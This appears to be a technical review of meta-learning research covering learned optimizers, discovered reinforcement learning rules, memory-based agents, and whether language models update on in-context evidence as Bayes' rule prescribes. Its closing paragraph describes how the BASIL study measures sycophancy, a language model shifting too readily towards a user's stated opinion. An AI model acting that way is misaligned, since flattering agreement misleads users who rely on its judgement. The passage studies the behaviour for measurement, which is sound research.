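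A small instability can go unnoticed in a short run. If each step multiplies an error by 1.001, the error grows by about 10% in 100 steps, sevenfold in 2,000, and by a factor of more than $10^{21}$ in 50,000. Instability also makes meta-training harder, because the loss after $t$ steps is a polynomial of degree $2t$ in $A$, and its gradient can become enormous. In the quadratic experiments, a well-chosen $\alpha$ led to nearly optimal behaviour within 1,000 rounds of meta-training. With poor choices, meta-training took up to 100 times as long or failed.

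Harrison and colleagues then modified the 197-weight optimizer to make STAR, which has only a handful of extra weights. They added a step based on Adam and a related momentum method, and the network controls the size of that step. They divided the learned part of the update by a running average of the gradient's size, so that the scale of the loss would matter less. They also applied strong weight decay to the optimizer's own weights, which keeps the learned part small.

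Both versions learned on a single task, training a small MLP for 2,000 steps to classify pictures of clothing. On four unfamiliar tasks, including training a transformer language model, the original optimizer diverged, while STAR kept lowering the loss if the researchers chose a suitable amount of weight decay. In other tests, STAR remained stable for almost 100 times as many steps as in meta-training. This kind of generalization therefore did not require a longer meta-training run or a wider range of tasks.

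### Width and depth

A step size that suits a narrow network can be far too large for a wide one. Each unit adds up inputs from $n$ units in the previous layer. Suppose those inputs are about 1 in size, and an update changes each incoming weight by 0.001 in directions that reinforce one another. The unit's total then changes by about 0.13 if $n$ is 128, but by about 8.2 if $n$ is 8,192.

Thérien and colleagues meta-trained optimizers on MLPs with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, using runs of 1,000 steps. On the same task, the standard MLP optimizer diverged at widths above 2,048. With larger images, it diverged at width 512, which meta-training had included. Training on several widths did not make it adjust its steps properly.

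The researchers adapted a method for transferring the settings of hand-written optimizers from narrow to wide networks. It divides the update of every hidden layer by the number of inputs:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{1}{n}\,\lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

The method also changes the starting weights and the scale of the output layer. With these changes, optimizers meta-trained on the same three widths could train MLPs of width 8,192. They also outperformed the standard versions on networks with 16 layers instead of three and on runs of 25,000 steps, although the theory covers only width. Thérien and colleagues suspect the method helps by keeping the target network's activations stable. If so, part of what looks like a bias towards shallow networks or short runs may come from badly scaled updates.

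### What the meta-objective rewards

VeLO's meta-training used only the final loss, so it did not penalize a slow start if the run ended well. VeLO also receives the planned length of the run in advance. Celo2's meta-training used the average loss, which rewards fast early progress. In an ImageNet test by Moudgil and colleagues, Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss (the loss on held-out data) in about half as many steps. The size of the target network's weights also changed in an unusual way during training under VeLO. The two optimizers differ in many other ways, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

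What an optimizer inherits also depends on whether its objective uses the loss on training data or on new data. Most of these optimizers learned to reduce training loss. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, learned optimizers overfitted with the amount of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) that suited AdamW. They did better with stronger augmentation, which made AdamW worse. One would expect this from optimizers rewarded only for fitting the training data, but the experiments did not isolate that cause.

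### Small tasks and large target networks

*Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) meta-trained an optimizer on only four tasks in 24 GPU-hours. In each task, a network with a single hidden layer of 32 units classified images from a different dataset, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The optimizer has an MLP that proposes an update for each weight and an LSTM that sets the overall step size during the run. The researchers first trained the MLP, then froze it and trained the LSTM.

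They used task augmentation to get more variety from four tasks. In each run, they divided the target network's starting weights by a random number $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, then multiplied the weights by $\tau$ whenever the network used them. The network computes the same function at the start, but it responds differently to updates. Under plain gradient descent, a step size of $\alpha$ on the rescaled weights has the same effect as a step size of $\tau^2\alpha$ on the original weights. An optimizer that had learned one fixed step size would do badly on most of these runs.

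The test covered 17 unfamiliar tasks, including language models and image transformers. The score was the best tuned Adam run's final loss divided by the learned optimizer's final loss, averaged over the middle half of the results. Celo scored 1.20, compared with 1.07 without task augmentation and 0.89 when its two parts were trained together. But every test run lasted 2,000 steps, no longer than the longest runs in meta-training. Celo later failed on large-scale tasks, a failure its developers attribute to the learned step-size schedule.

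Celo2 therefore leaves the step size and its schedule to the user. Its MLP outputs only a direction for each weight, and a fixed formula determines the typical size of the update. If $U$ is the matrix of outputs for a weight matrix $W$, the update is

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\frac{O(U)}{\operatorname{rms}(O(U))}$$

where $\eta$ is the user's step size and rms is the root mean square of the entries. The operation $O$, called orthogonalization, makes the update about equally strong in every direction of the matrix. It comes from Muon, a hand-written optimizer from 2024. Adam handles some of the remaining weights, such as those that represent individual words.

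Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training on the same kind of small image tasks. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. Training stayed stable, and Celo2 did better than AdamW and VeLO. Celo2 also worked for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, 25 times as many as in its longest meta-training run. On Atari games it matched AdamW, while agents trained with VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores.

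### Fixed structure and learned parts

Moudgil and colleagues tested which parts of their design mattered by training a language model of 30 million parameters with several versions of a simpler Celo2, which uses no orthogonalization:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| With a learned magnitude as well as a direction | 3.900 |
| Without normalizing the size of the output | 3.961 |
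| Without task augmentation | 4.417 |

Normalization prevents the optimizer from carrying over a step size that only suited tiny networks. Letting it learn a magnitude made the result worse, so having less to learn helped here. Task augmentation made the largest difference, which shows that varied training still matters. However, this variety came from one formula, which encodes the researchers' prior knowledge that an update rule should work at any scale. VeLO had relied on a much larger collection of tasks that required more compute.

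The researchers meta-trained Celo2 only on images, but they also chose some of its settings, including the size of its MLP, based on results on this language model.

A comparison with Muon gives a clearer idea of how much the learned part of Celo2 contributes. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the MLP's output instead of a plain momentum average. On a language model with 124 million parameters, its final loss was 3.3559 and Muon's was 3.3564. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the hand-written structure they share seems to account for nearly all of the final result.

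Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restrict the learned part in another way. Their optimizer stores averages $S_h$ of past gradients from separate periods of the run. A network with about 37,000 weights then decides how to mix them:

$$\Delta\theta=-s\sum_h c_h S_h,\qquad c_h\ge 0,\quad \sum_h c_h=1$$

The coefficients $c_h$ and the overall size $s$ apply to a whole group of up to 256 weights. The optimizer can produce a bad mixture or step size, but every update still follows a weighted average of gradients from the current run, not a direction learned on other networks.

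Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on classification runs of 160 steps, with target networks of at most 8,450 parameters. The learned optimizer then trained BERT-Tiny, a small language model that fills in missing words, for 250,000 steps. The learned optimizer reached a validation loss of 3.54, compared with 3.74 for Adam at default settings. On GPT-Tiny, which predicts the next word, Adam was slightly better, with a loss of 4.185 against 4.199.

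Choi and colleagues also report that the learned optimizer tied with Adam on BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters, when Adam handled the word representations and output layer. Both runs ended with a loss of 7.41, about twice that of the much smaller BERT-Tiny. Neither optimizer seems to have trained BERT-Base properly, so the tie is poor evidence that the learned optimizer works at that scale.

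### Where hand-written optimizers still win

Default Adam is a weak baseline. When Choi and colleagues tuned hand-written optimizers for each task, AdamW reached 33.5% accuracy on an image transformer, against 31.2% for the learned optimizer. Two tuned optimizers also beat the learned optimizer on GPT-Tiny. Averaged over all 12 tasks, the learned optimizer still did best, improving on default Adam by 5.3%, compared with 3.7% for gradient descent with momentum, the best tuned alternative. Tuning AdamW for the image transformer took more than eight times as much computation as meta-training the learned optimizer.

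The same test shows how much an optimizer's ranking can depend on tuning. Celo2 came out 6% worse than default Adam, probably because the researchers used its recommended settings without adjusting the step size for each task. VeLO, which sets its own step size, had the best result of any optimizer on the image transformer (35.2%) and on GPT-Tiny, so its compute-intensive meta-training still helps on small models.

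Tuning also makes Thérien and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Their width-aware optimizers had better average ranks than AdamW on very wide networks, but the researchers had tuned AdamW at width 1,024 and did not retune it for the wider networks. AdamW might have done better if it had been tuned for each width.

With the longer meta-training runs and the imitation stage, Huang and colleagues' version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones, and suggest larger meta-training tasks and width-aware scaling as remedies. Celo2 also needs memory for about five copies of the target network's weights, compared with three for Adam, and takes about 1.3 times as long because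 of orthogonalization.

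## What do learned reinforcement learning rules inherit from their environments?

A learned optimizer lowers a loss it is given. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions determine what data it gets, and rewards may arrive long after the actions that led to them. A learned rule for this setting therefore also needs assumptions about which actions led to a reward and how long to explore before settling on a strategy. It learns these assumptions from the environments used in meta-training, such as games, mazes or robot simulations.

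Meta-reinforcement learning produces two kinds of system, memory-based agents and discovered update rules. A memory-based agent enters a new environment with fixed weights and adapts through its memory, usually within a few episodes (attempts at the task). It is fast because it starts with learned behaviour, but that behaviour has to suit the new environment. A discovered rule carries over only a way of learning. It computes the weight updates for a new agent, which starts from random weights in each environment and often trains for millions of steps.

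### Agents that learn in memory

RL² (2016) is the classic memory-based agent. A recurrent network receives the current state, its last action, the reward and a signal marking the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between episodes in the same environment, so information from one episode can help in the next. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) notes that newer agents often use transformers, which process the record of past steps directly instead of keeping a running summary.

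RL² learns nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour on bandits, but it has done much worse on harder tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that it improved slightly early in training on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, then learned hardly anything more. The survey attributes this to one recurrent network having to hold the strategies for every environment in the distribution. RL² still did better than MAML in environments outside that distribution. On tasks such as making a simulated runner match a target speed, it scored about −150, while MAML did no better than −400.

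Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, gave the agent a memory that itself learns by gradient descent. The memory is a small model $f$ with weights $M$. At each step, the agent turns its latest experience into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory takes a gradient step towards predicting one from the other:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla_M\,\tfrac12\big\|f_M(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2$$

The weights $M$ reset at the start of each episode, and a separate component stores a summary of each earlier episode. Meta-training determines the starting value of $M$ and how experience becomes keys and values, so the agent inherits its memory's prediction targets.

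Najar and colleagues tested METTA on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. After training on 10 or 45 families of tasks, the agent succeeded more than 50% of the time on families not included in its training. It beat other methods by up to about 40 percentage points, and RL² generalized much worse.

The researchers attribute METTA's success on new families partly to the learning memory, but it probably owes more to skills stored in the fixed weights. When they switched off the memory's updates, METTA did about as well on the version with ten training families. The agent could see the goal's position there, so it mainly had to recognise the kind of task. The updates mattered when the agent had to discover something hidden, such as the exit of a maze or the place to push an object to. In the pushing task, METTA without updates started far behind and had not caught up after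 25 episodes.

Meta-World looks harder in Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned from recorded data instead of live practice, and entirely new environments remained difficult for every method they tried, including their own. They also worked out where the errors come from. Their agent infers which task it faces and conditions a model of the environment on that guess. The error in the value it predicts is at most

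$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P$$

where $\epsilon^R$ is the error in predicted rewards, $\epsilon^P$ the error in predicted next states, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound multiplies $\epsilon^P$ by 9,900 times the largest reward, so a small error about the environment can matter a great deal. Both errors have three sources, which are simplifying the state, modelling it inaccurately and misidentifying the task. When Nakhaei and colleagues measured these for the predicted states, misidentifying the task was the largest in most experiments.

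Language models can also serve as memory-based agents. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained them on four kinds of household task in a text-based simulation, including cleaning and heating objects, and tested them on two others, cooling objects and moving two objects. With meta-reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded on 81.0% of the cooling tasks, compared with 58.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On the two-object tasks, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. Although the new tasks closely resemble the training tasks, the meta-trained agent's success rate on the two-object tasks was little more than half its rate on familiar tasks.

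Theory promises little for environments further away. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds how much reward an agent can lose when it moves from training environments to different ones. For rewards between 0 and 1, the part of the bound due to the mismatch is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the training and test environments. It covers differences in starting states, in the effects of actions and in rewards. As in the transfer bound for in-context learning, more training tasks from the same distribution do not reduce this part. The guarantee also runs out quickly. Total discounted reward can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so once $D$ reaches 0.5 the bound allows the agent to lose everything.

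### Rules discovered in toy worlds

For a discovered rule, the designers can choose its inputs so that it applies to very different environments. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, did this with the Learned Policy Gradient, or LPG. An agent outputs the probabilities of its actions, $\pi$, and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers whose meaning nobody specifies. An LSTM reads the agent's recent experience backwards, from the latest step to the earliest, and outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$ for each step. The agent's weights then change in the direction

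$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat\pi-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

If $\hat\pi$ is positive, action $a$ becomes more likely in state $s$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha_y$, moves the agent's vector towards the target. During meta-training, the vector came to encode something like a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. A version of LPG that used an ordinary value function from the start did much worse.

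The LSTM's inputs are the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode has ended, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, and the agent's vectors for the current and next states. Because the LSTM does not receive the observation or which action the agent chose, the same rule can train an agent whose input is a grid position or one whose input is a screen. Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments, most of which were small grid worlds where an agent collects objects. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, on most of these environments and also trained agents to play several Atari games.

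In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined how the choice of grid worlds affects transfer. They drew sets of grid worlds at random from one distribution, varying the number in each set, and meta-trained LPG on each set. Rules learned from larger sets did better on MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. The trend was statistically significant overall and on three of the four games.

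They then chose grid worlds by what they call algorithmic regret, which is how far an agent trained with a hand-written algorithm outperforms one trained with the learned rule. Meta-training returned more often to worlds with higher regret, which improved performance on both grid worlds and Atari. The hand-written algorithm also influences what the rule inherits, because a world in which neither agent learns anything has no regret and gets no extra meta-training.

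### How DiscoRL works

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled up rule discovery in a paper in Nature. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network called the meta-network. Each agent outputs a policy $\pi$, a prediction vector $y$ for the state and another, $z$, for each action. The meta-network reads a stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and returns a target for each output. The agent then lowers the loss

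$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y_\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat z\,\|\,z_\theta)+L_{\text{aux}}$$

The targets carry hats, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ covers predictions that the designers defined by hand. Because the meta-network starts with random weights, its targets are meaningless at first. Meta-training improves them by following the meta-gradient. If $\eta$ stands for the meta-network's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the agent's expected reward, the chain rule gives

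$$\nabla_\eta J=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

The first factor describes how the agent's weights would have differed if the meta-network had been slightly different, and the second describes how that difference in weights affects the agent's reward. If the meta-network's targets made turning left more likely, and turning left then earned more reward, the meta-gradient strengthens whatever in the meta-network produced those targets. Oh and colleagues averaged these gradients over a large population of agents in different environments.

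DiscoRL had several assumptions built in before discovery began. Like LPG's, its meta-network receives predictions and rewards but no observations, so it can't learn a rule that treats images differently from text. Actions have to be discrete, which rules out setting a robot joint's torque directly. One of the hand-defined predictions is the action value, the expected future reward after each action, so DiscoRL did not have to discover this concept the way LPG did.

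The meta-gradient also follows the effects of a target through only 20 of the agent's updates. Like the truncated training runs of learned optimizers, this gives little credit to a change whose benefits appear much later. Exploration is an obvious example, since an agent may have to try unrewarded actions for a long time.

Luo (2026), *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, provides some evidence of such a limit. One of its tests was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must make a series of correct moves before it finds the reward. Agents trained with a version of DiscoRL solved it in most runs up to a depth of 12, the same depth that two older hand-written algorithms, A2C and DQN, reached. DiscoRL had not discovered a better way to explore, though we can't tell from this experiment whether the 20-update window was the reason.

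### More environments and harder ones

Oh and colleagues first discovered the Disco57 rule on 57 Atari games. Its agents reached an average score of 13.86, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. That score beat existing hand-written rules, but it was measured on the same games used to discover the rule. Disco57 also performed well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used to discover it. New agents still had to learn each game, using the same rule.

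The researchers then added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the training set and discovered Disco103 on the resulting 103 environments. Disco103 outperformed Disco57 on every benchmark other than Atari. The gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are unsurprising, since Disco103 was trained on them. The gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are more informative because neither rule was trained on those environments.

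The kind of environment mattered as well as the number. A rule discovered on 57 grid worlds did far worse on Atari than Disco57, which also came from 57 environments. LPG had shown that a rule discovered on grid worlds can work on Atari, but grid worlds apparently don't include enough of the problems that a strong rule has to solve.

### Reward scale and the rule's own memory

The meta-network also has a memory that persists while it trains an agent, so a discovered rule can adapt to an environment much as a memory-based agent does. Luo tested what this memory contributes in Disco103, using simple games such as Catch, where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball.

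Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged, but it changes the numbers the rule receives. With its memory intact, Disco103 learned Catch well at every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, Disco103 learned well only at multipliers from 1 to 1,000. So in Catch, Disco103 needed its memory to adjust to unusually small rewards. In MinAtar's version of Breakout, resetting the memory did not narrow the range.

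A memory built up in one environment can harm learning in another. Luo took the memory that Disco103 had built up on Catch with very large rewards and used it to train a new agent with very small ones. The agent scored 0.53 (1 is perfect) when the memory could keep changing, but only 0.02 when Luo restored the old memory after every update. With a memory from an environment with equally small rewards, the agent scored 0.90 when the memory could change and 0.93 when it was restored, so holding the memory fixed did no damage when its content suited the new environment.

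Luo also reversed the effect of the actions in Catch halfway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but only because DQN had a larger replay buffer (the store of past experience an algorithm learns from) and so kept learning from outdated experience. With buffers of equal size, DQN did slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo emptied both buffers at the switch.

### Environments made of random networks

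Human-designed games are a limited supply. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, replaced them with random neural networks and followed DiscoRL's discovery procedure on a much smaller budget. In each game, the state is a list of 32 numbers and the agent has four actions. One random network determines how the state changes. A second defines a hidden strategy, and a third scores the state that results from each action:

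$$r_t=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t\ne\pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\}+\tfrac12 f(s_{t+1})$$

The agent loses half a point whenever its action differs from the hidden strategy's choice, and it gains or loses up to another half point depending on the next state. Every game lasts 128 steps. Gaspard kept only games in which a variant of DQN had learned to beat constant actions and repeating patterns, and chose 16 of these for discovery.

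The resulting rule trained agents better than its untrained version did on all 26 games in the evaluation. On four random games that Gaspard had held back, its agents covered on average 96% of the distance between random play and DQN. Games designed by people were harder:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
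| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

These are mean scores of five agents after four million steps. The random games gave informative rewards at every step, so a rule may have done well on them without learning to assign credit over long periods. Acrobot requires that ability, because the agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build momentum and loses a point at every step until the arm reaches the goal. GREMLIN's agents almost always failed at Acrobot after 500,000 steps, though four of the five had learned it by four million.

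The environments may not be the only cause. GREMLIN's discovery used about 225 million steps, while Disco57's used roughly 34 billion. Gaspard also ran discovery only once. Using DQN to select the games may also have favoured it in the comparison on random games.

Disco103's results in the table also need a caveat, because the rule was tested under different conditions from those it was trained in. The agents used to train it learned from images for at least 20 million steps. The agents in the table learned for four million steps and, in the Atari games, read the console's memory instead of the screen. Disco103 may have inherited a pace of learning that suits longer training runs.

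### Rules proposed by language models

A language model can also propose update rules as computer code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with neural networks meta-trained by evolution or meta-gradients. In one comparison, the learned part was a penalty that keeps an agent's policy from changing too much in a single update. The researchers meta-trained on a simulated four-legged robot or on MinAtar, then tested the rules in other environments as well.

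The rules from the language model, o3-mini, did worst in the environments used for meta-training and best outside them. The model had started from the penalty in PPO, a widely used algorithm, and its proposals stayed close to that penalty. These rules therefore inherited much of their bias from an algorithm that people had designed and tested on many problems. The evolved networks fitted their training environments more closely, which helped less in other environments.

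The pattern did not hold for everything Goldie and colleagues tried. For a simple learned optimizer, the language model's proposals did best both inside and outside the training environments. For an optimizer with many unusual inputs, its proposals failed badly, and much of the code produced errors. When the model started from Adam instead, its best proposal was nearly identical to Adam and again did better than the evolved network outside the training environments. The language model's rules also had an advantage, because the researchers tuned the starting algorithm's settings, such as its step size, for each test environment. They meta-trained each rule only once. Stronger language models may also handle complicated inputs better than o3-mini did.

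A rule written as code can still depend on the setting in which it was selected. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), every candidate rule trained the same small network with the same optimizer and step size. This makes the comparison fair, but selection then favours rules that suit that network and optimizer.

### A partner that is also learning

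None of the environments used to produce Disco103 contained other learners. Unlike a maze's layout, a partner's behaviour may change in response to an agent's habits. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 with partners that were learning at the same time and compared it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

They explain the difficulty by writing out the meta-gradient for two learners. Let $F$ be the agent's current policy, $F'$ and $P'$ the agent's and the partner's policies after the next update, and $J$ the agent's expected reward. Then

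$$\nabla_\eta J=\Big(\frac{\partial F'}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{F'}J+\Big(\frac{\partial P'}{\partial F}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{P'}J$$

The second term covers the partner's response to the agent's behaviour. It was always absent in Disco103's training, so meta-training could not have shaped the rule to anticipate such responses. But MAPPO also omits the term, so the term can't explain differences between Disco103 and MAPPO.

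In a navigation task where both agents have to reach their goals, the pair's score rose by 1.07 after about 131,000 steps of training with Disco103. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The gain came from the partner and from how the two had adjusted to each other, not from the agent becoming better on its own.

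With eight times as much training, Disco103's pairs overtook MAPPO's in score, 1.83 to 1.74. They still reached all their goals in only 68% of episodes, against 95% for MAPPO, although Luo and Li present the result as a reversal. With unfamiliar partners, Disco103's rate was 46% and MAPPO's was 95%. Disco103's agents seem to have learned to get close to the goals, which raises the score, without reliably finishing the task. Their rate with unfamiliar partners was higher, at 56%, if their training partner had learned in a separate copy of the environment and so could not adapt to them.

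Disco103 benefited from a responsive partner in another task, where two agents fly in formation and one can shelter the other from the wind. When the partner learned from their shared experience, Disco103 learned about equally well at every strength of the sheltering effect. When the partner learned separately, Disco103 did worse, and its performance fell further as the effect became stronger. So a rule learned in environments that don't learn can still work with a partner that does, at least when the two are physically coupled.

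Luo and Li compared agents trained with MAPPO and Disco103 in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with, while Disco103's scored 2.8. But with ten unfamiliar partners, MAPPO's agents averaged 3.0 and Disco103's averaged 10.0. MAPPO's agents and their new partners blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103's. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's pairs had settled into rigid habits while Disco103's agents stayed flexible.

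Their figures can also be read less favorably. Disco103's agents scored about 13.3 with the same unfamiliar partners before any training, so training made them worse too, though by less. Some of those partners follow a script and can evidently make soup without much help, because an untrained agent paired with one of them scored about 64. An agent that has learned little and mostly stays out of the way would therefore do well in this test. Disco103's agents scored 2.8 with their own partners, which suggests that they had learned little.

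## Do language models update on a user's choices as Bayes' rule prescribes?

The memory-based agents described above adapt without changing their weights because meta-training rewarded them for it. Large language models also adapt this way, through in-context learning, although most of their training is predicting the next word of ordinary text. If the examples in the prompt are a user's past choices, the model acts as a value learner. It might infer from five flight bookings that a traveller cares more about price than speed, and recommend the sixth flight accordingly.

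Xie and others proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. Most documents keep the same format and subject over long stretches, so to predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the earlier text what kind of document it is processing. On this account, the model treats a prompt full of examples as one more document and infers which task would have produced it. The argument resembles the derivation for meta-trained predictors, with documents in place of tasks. But nobody can write down the prior that internet text implies, so there is usually no exact posterior to compare with a language model's predictions. Researchers have therefore tested the idea on problems simple enough that the Bayesian answer can be calculated.

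### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, first measured language models' priors. They used 50 wordings of a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow users' requests) generally gave heads a probability of 60–80%, whatever the bias was. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated bias slightly better, mostly for coins that always land the same way.

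Past flips had more effect than a stated bias. Three flips in the prompt brought the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, much closer to the right distribution, though even 100 flips did not close the gap completely. To find out how much weight each flip received, Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. They then fitted a rule that keeps running counts of heads, $a$, and tails, $b$, and shrinks both before adding each new flip:

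$$a\leftarrow\gamma a+\mathbf{1}\{\text{heads}\},\qquad b\leftarrow\gamma b+\mathbf{1}\{\text{tails}\},\qquad \text{forecast}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $\gamma=1$, this is the exact Bayesian update for a coin with a fixed bias. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. In a long sequence, the newest flip has a weight of $1-\gamma$ in the forecast, or 12% and 53% for these two models. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would give each of 100 flips a weight of about 1%.

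Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are broadly Bayesian and that most of their errors come from poor priors. That conclusion seems too favourable to the models at the lower values of $\gamma$. If the latest flip counts for more than all the earlier ones together, a learner can't settle on a fixed bias however many flips it sees. But the coin in this test did change, and a Bayesian learner whose prior allowed for changes would also give more weight to recent flips. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a faulty update from a prior in which biases drift.

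*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins with a fixed bias. Each model saw 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation. The exact forecast for heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), as in the coin task that Ortega and colleagues gave a small LSTM. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently went close to 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give visibly different forecasts when all the flips arrived in a single prompt, although the exact forecast is the same either way.

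Larger models may overshoot even if they have estimated the coin's bias well. The prompt asked them to predict the next flip, and the researchers measured the probability of each answer. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, "heads" is the best single answer, so a model trained extensively to give the best answer might put nearly all its probability there.

### Forecasts that drift

Another test does not require knowing the model's prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which must hold for a Bayesian learner if the order of the data carries no information:

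$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

After $n$ observations, the forecast for the next one must equal the forecast for any later one. For example, after one head, the two-coin learner from earlier gives another head a probability of 0.58. Suppose it now generates the next toss itself, using that probability, and treats the result as data. Its forecast rises to 0.638 if the toss is heads and falls to 0.5 if it is tails. The average is 0.58 × 0.638 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.58, so on average the generated toss does not change the forecast.

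Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three synthetic problems. The models' forecasts did not drift over short stretches of generated data, as Bayes' rule requires, but they drifted over longer ones in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If the drug company asks a language model to fill in the rest, its prediction for a given patient may depend on the order in which it fills them in, although the trial's design makes the order irrelevant.

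They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which follows for data of this kind. The reverse does not hold, since a learner can pass the test without being Bayesian in the intended sense. The discounting rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted is an example. If the two counts add up to $S$ and the current forecast is $p$, then $a=pS$, and after one generated flip the expected forecast is

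$$\frac{\gamma pS+p}{\gamma S+1}=p$$

So a learner that forgets old flips passes the test exactly, and drifting and forgetting are separate departures from Bayes' rule.

### Inferring a type and using it

Samanta and colleagues also tested inference about people. They defined four types of user from a collection of film ratings and replaced the film titles with anonymous labels, so that knowledge of the films could not help. The models saw up to 50 ratings from one user and estimated both the user's type and the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better, but this did not reliably improve their rating predictions. Some gap between the models and the exact Bayesian calculation was to be expected, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for each film, while the calculation used the full distribution. Even so, a model that correctly identifies a user's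 type may still recommend the wrong film.

Users also state opinions, which a rational listener would treat as evidence. Some agreement with a user may therefore be justified, which makes sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, hard to measure. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same opinion either to an unnamed third party or to the user, and counts the extra shift towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. It also asks the model for its prior probability that a claim is true and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, then applies Bayes' rule to these numbers. If the prior is 0.5 and the evidence has probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, the posterior should be 0.67, so a model that reports 0.9 has updated more than its own probabilities justify.

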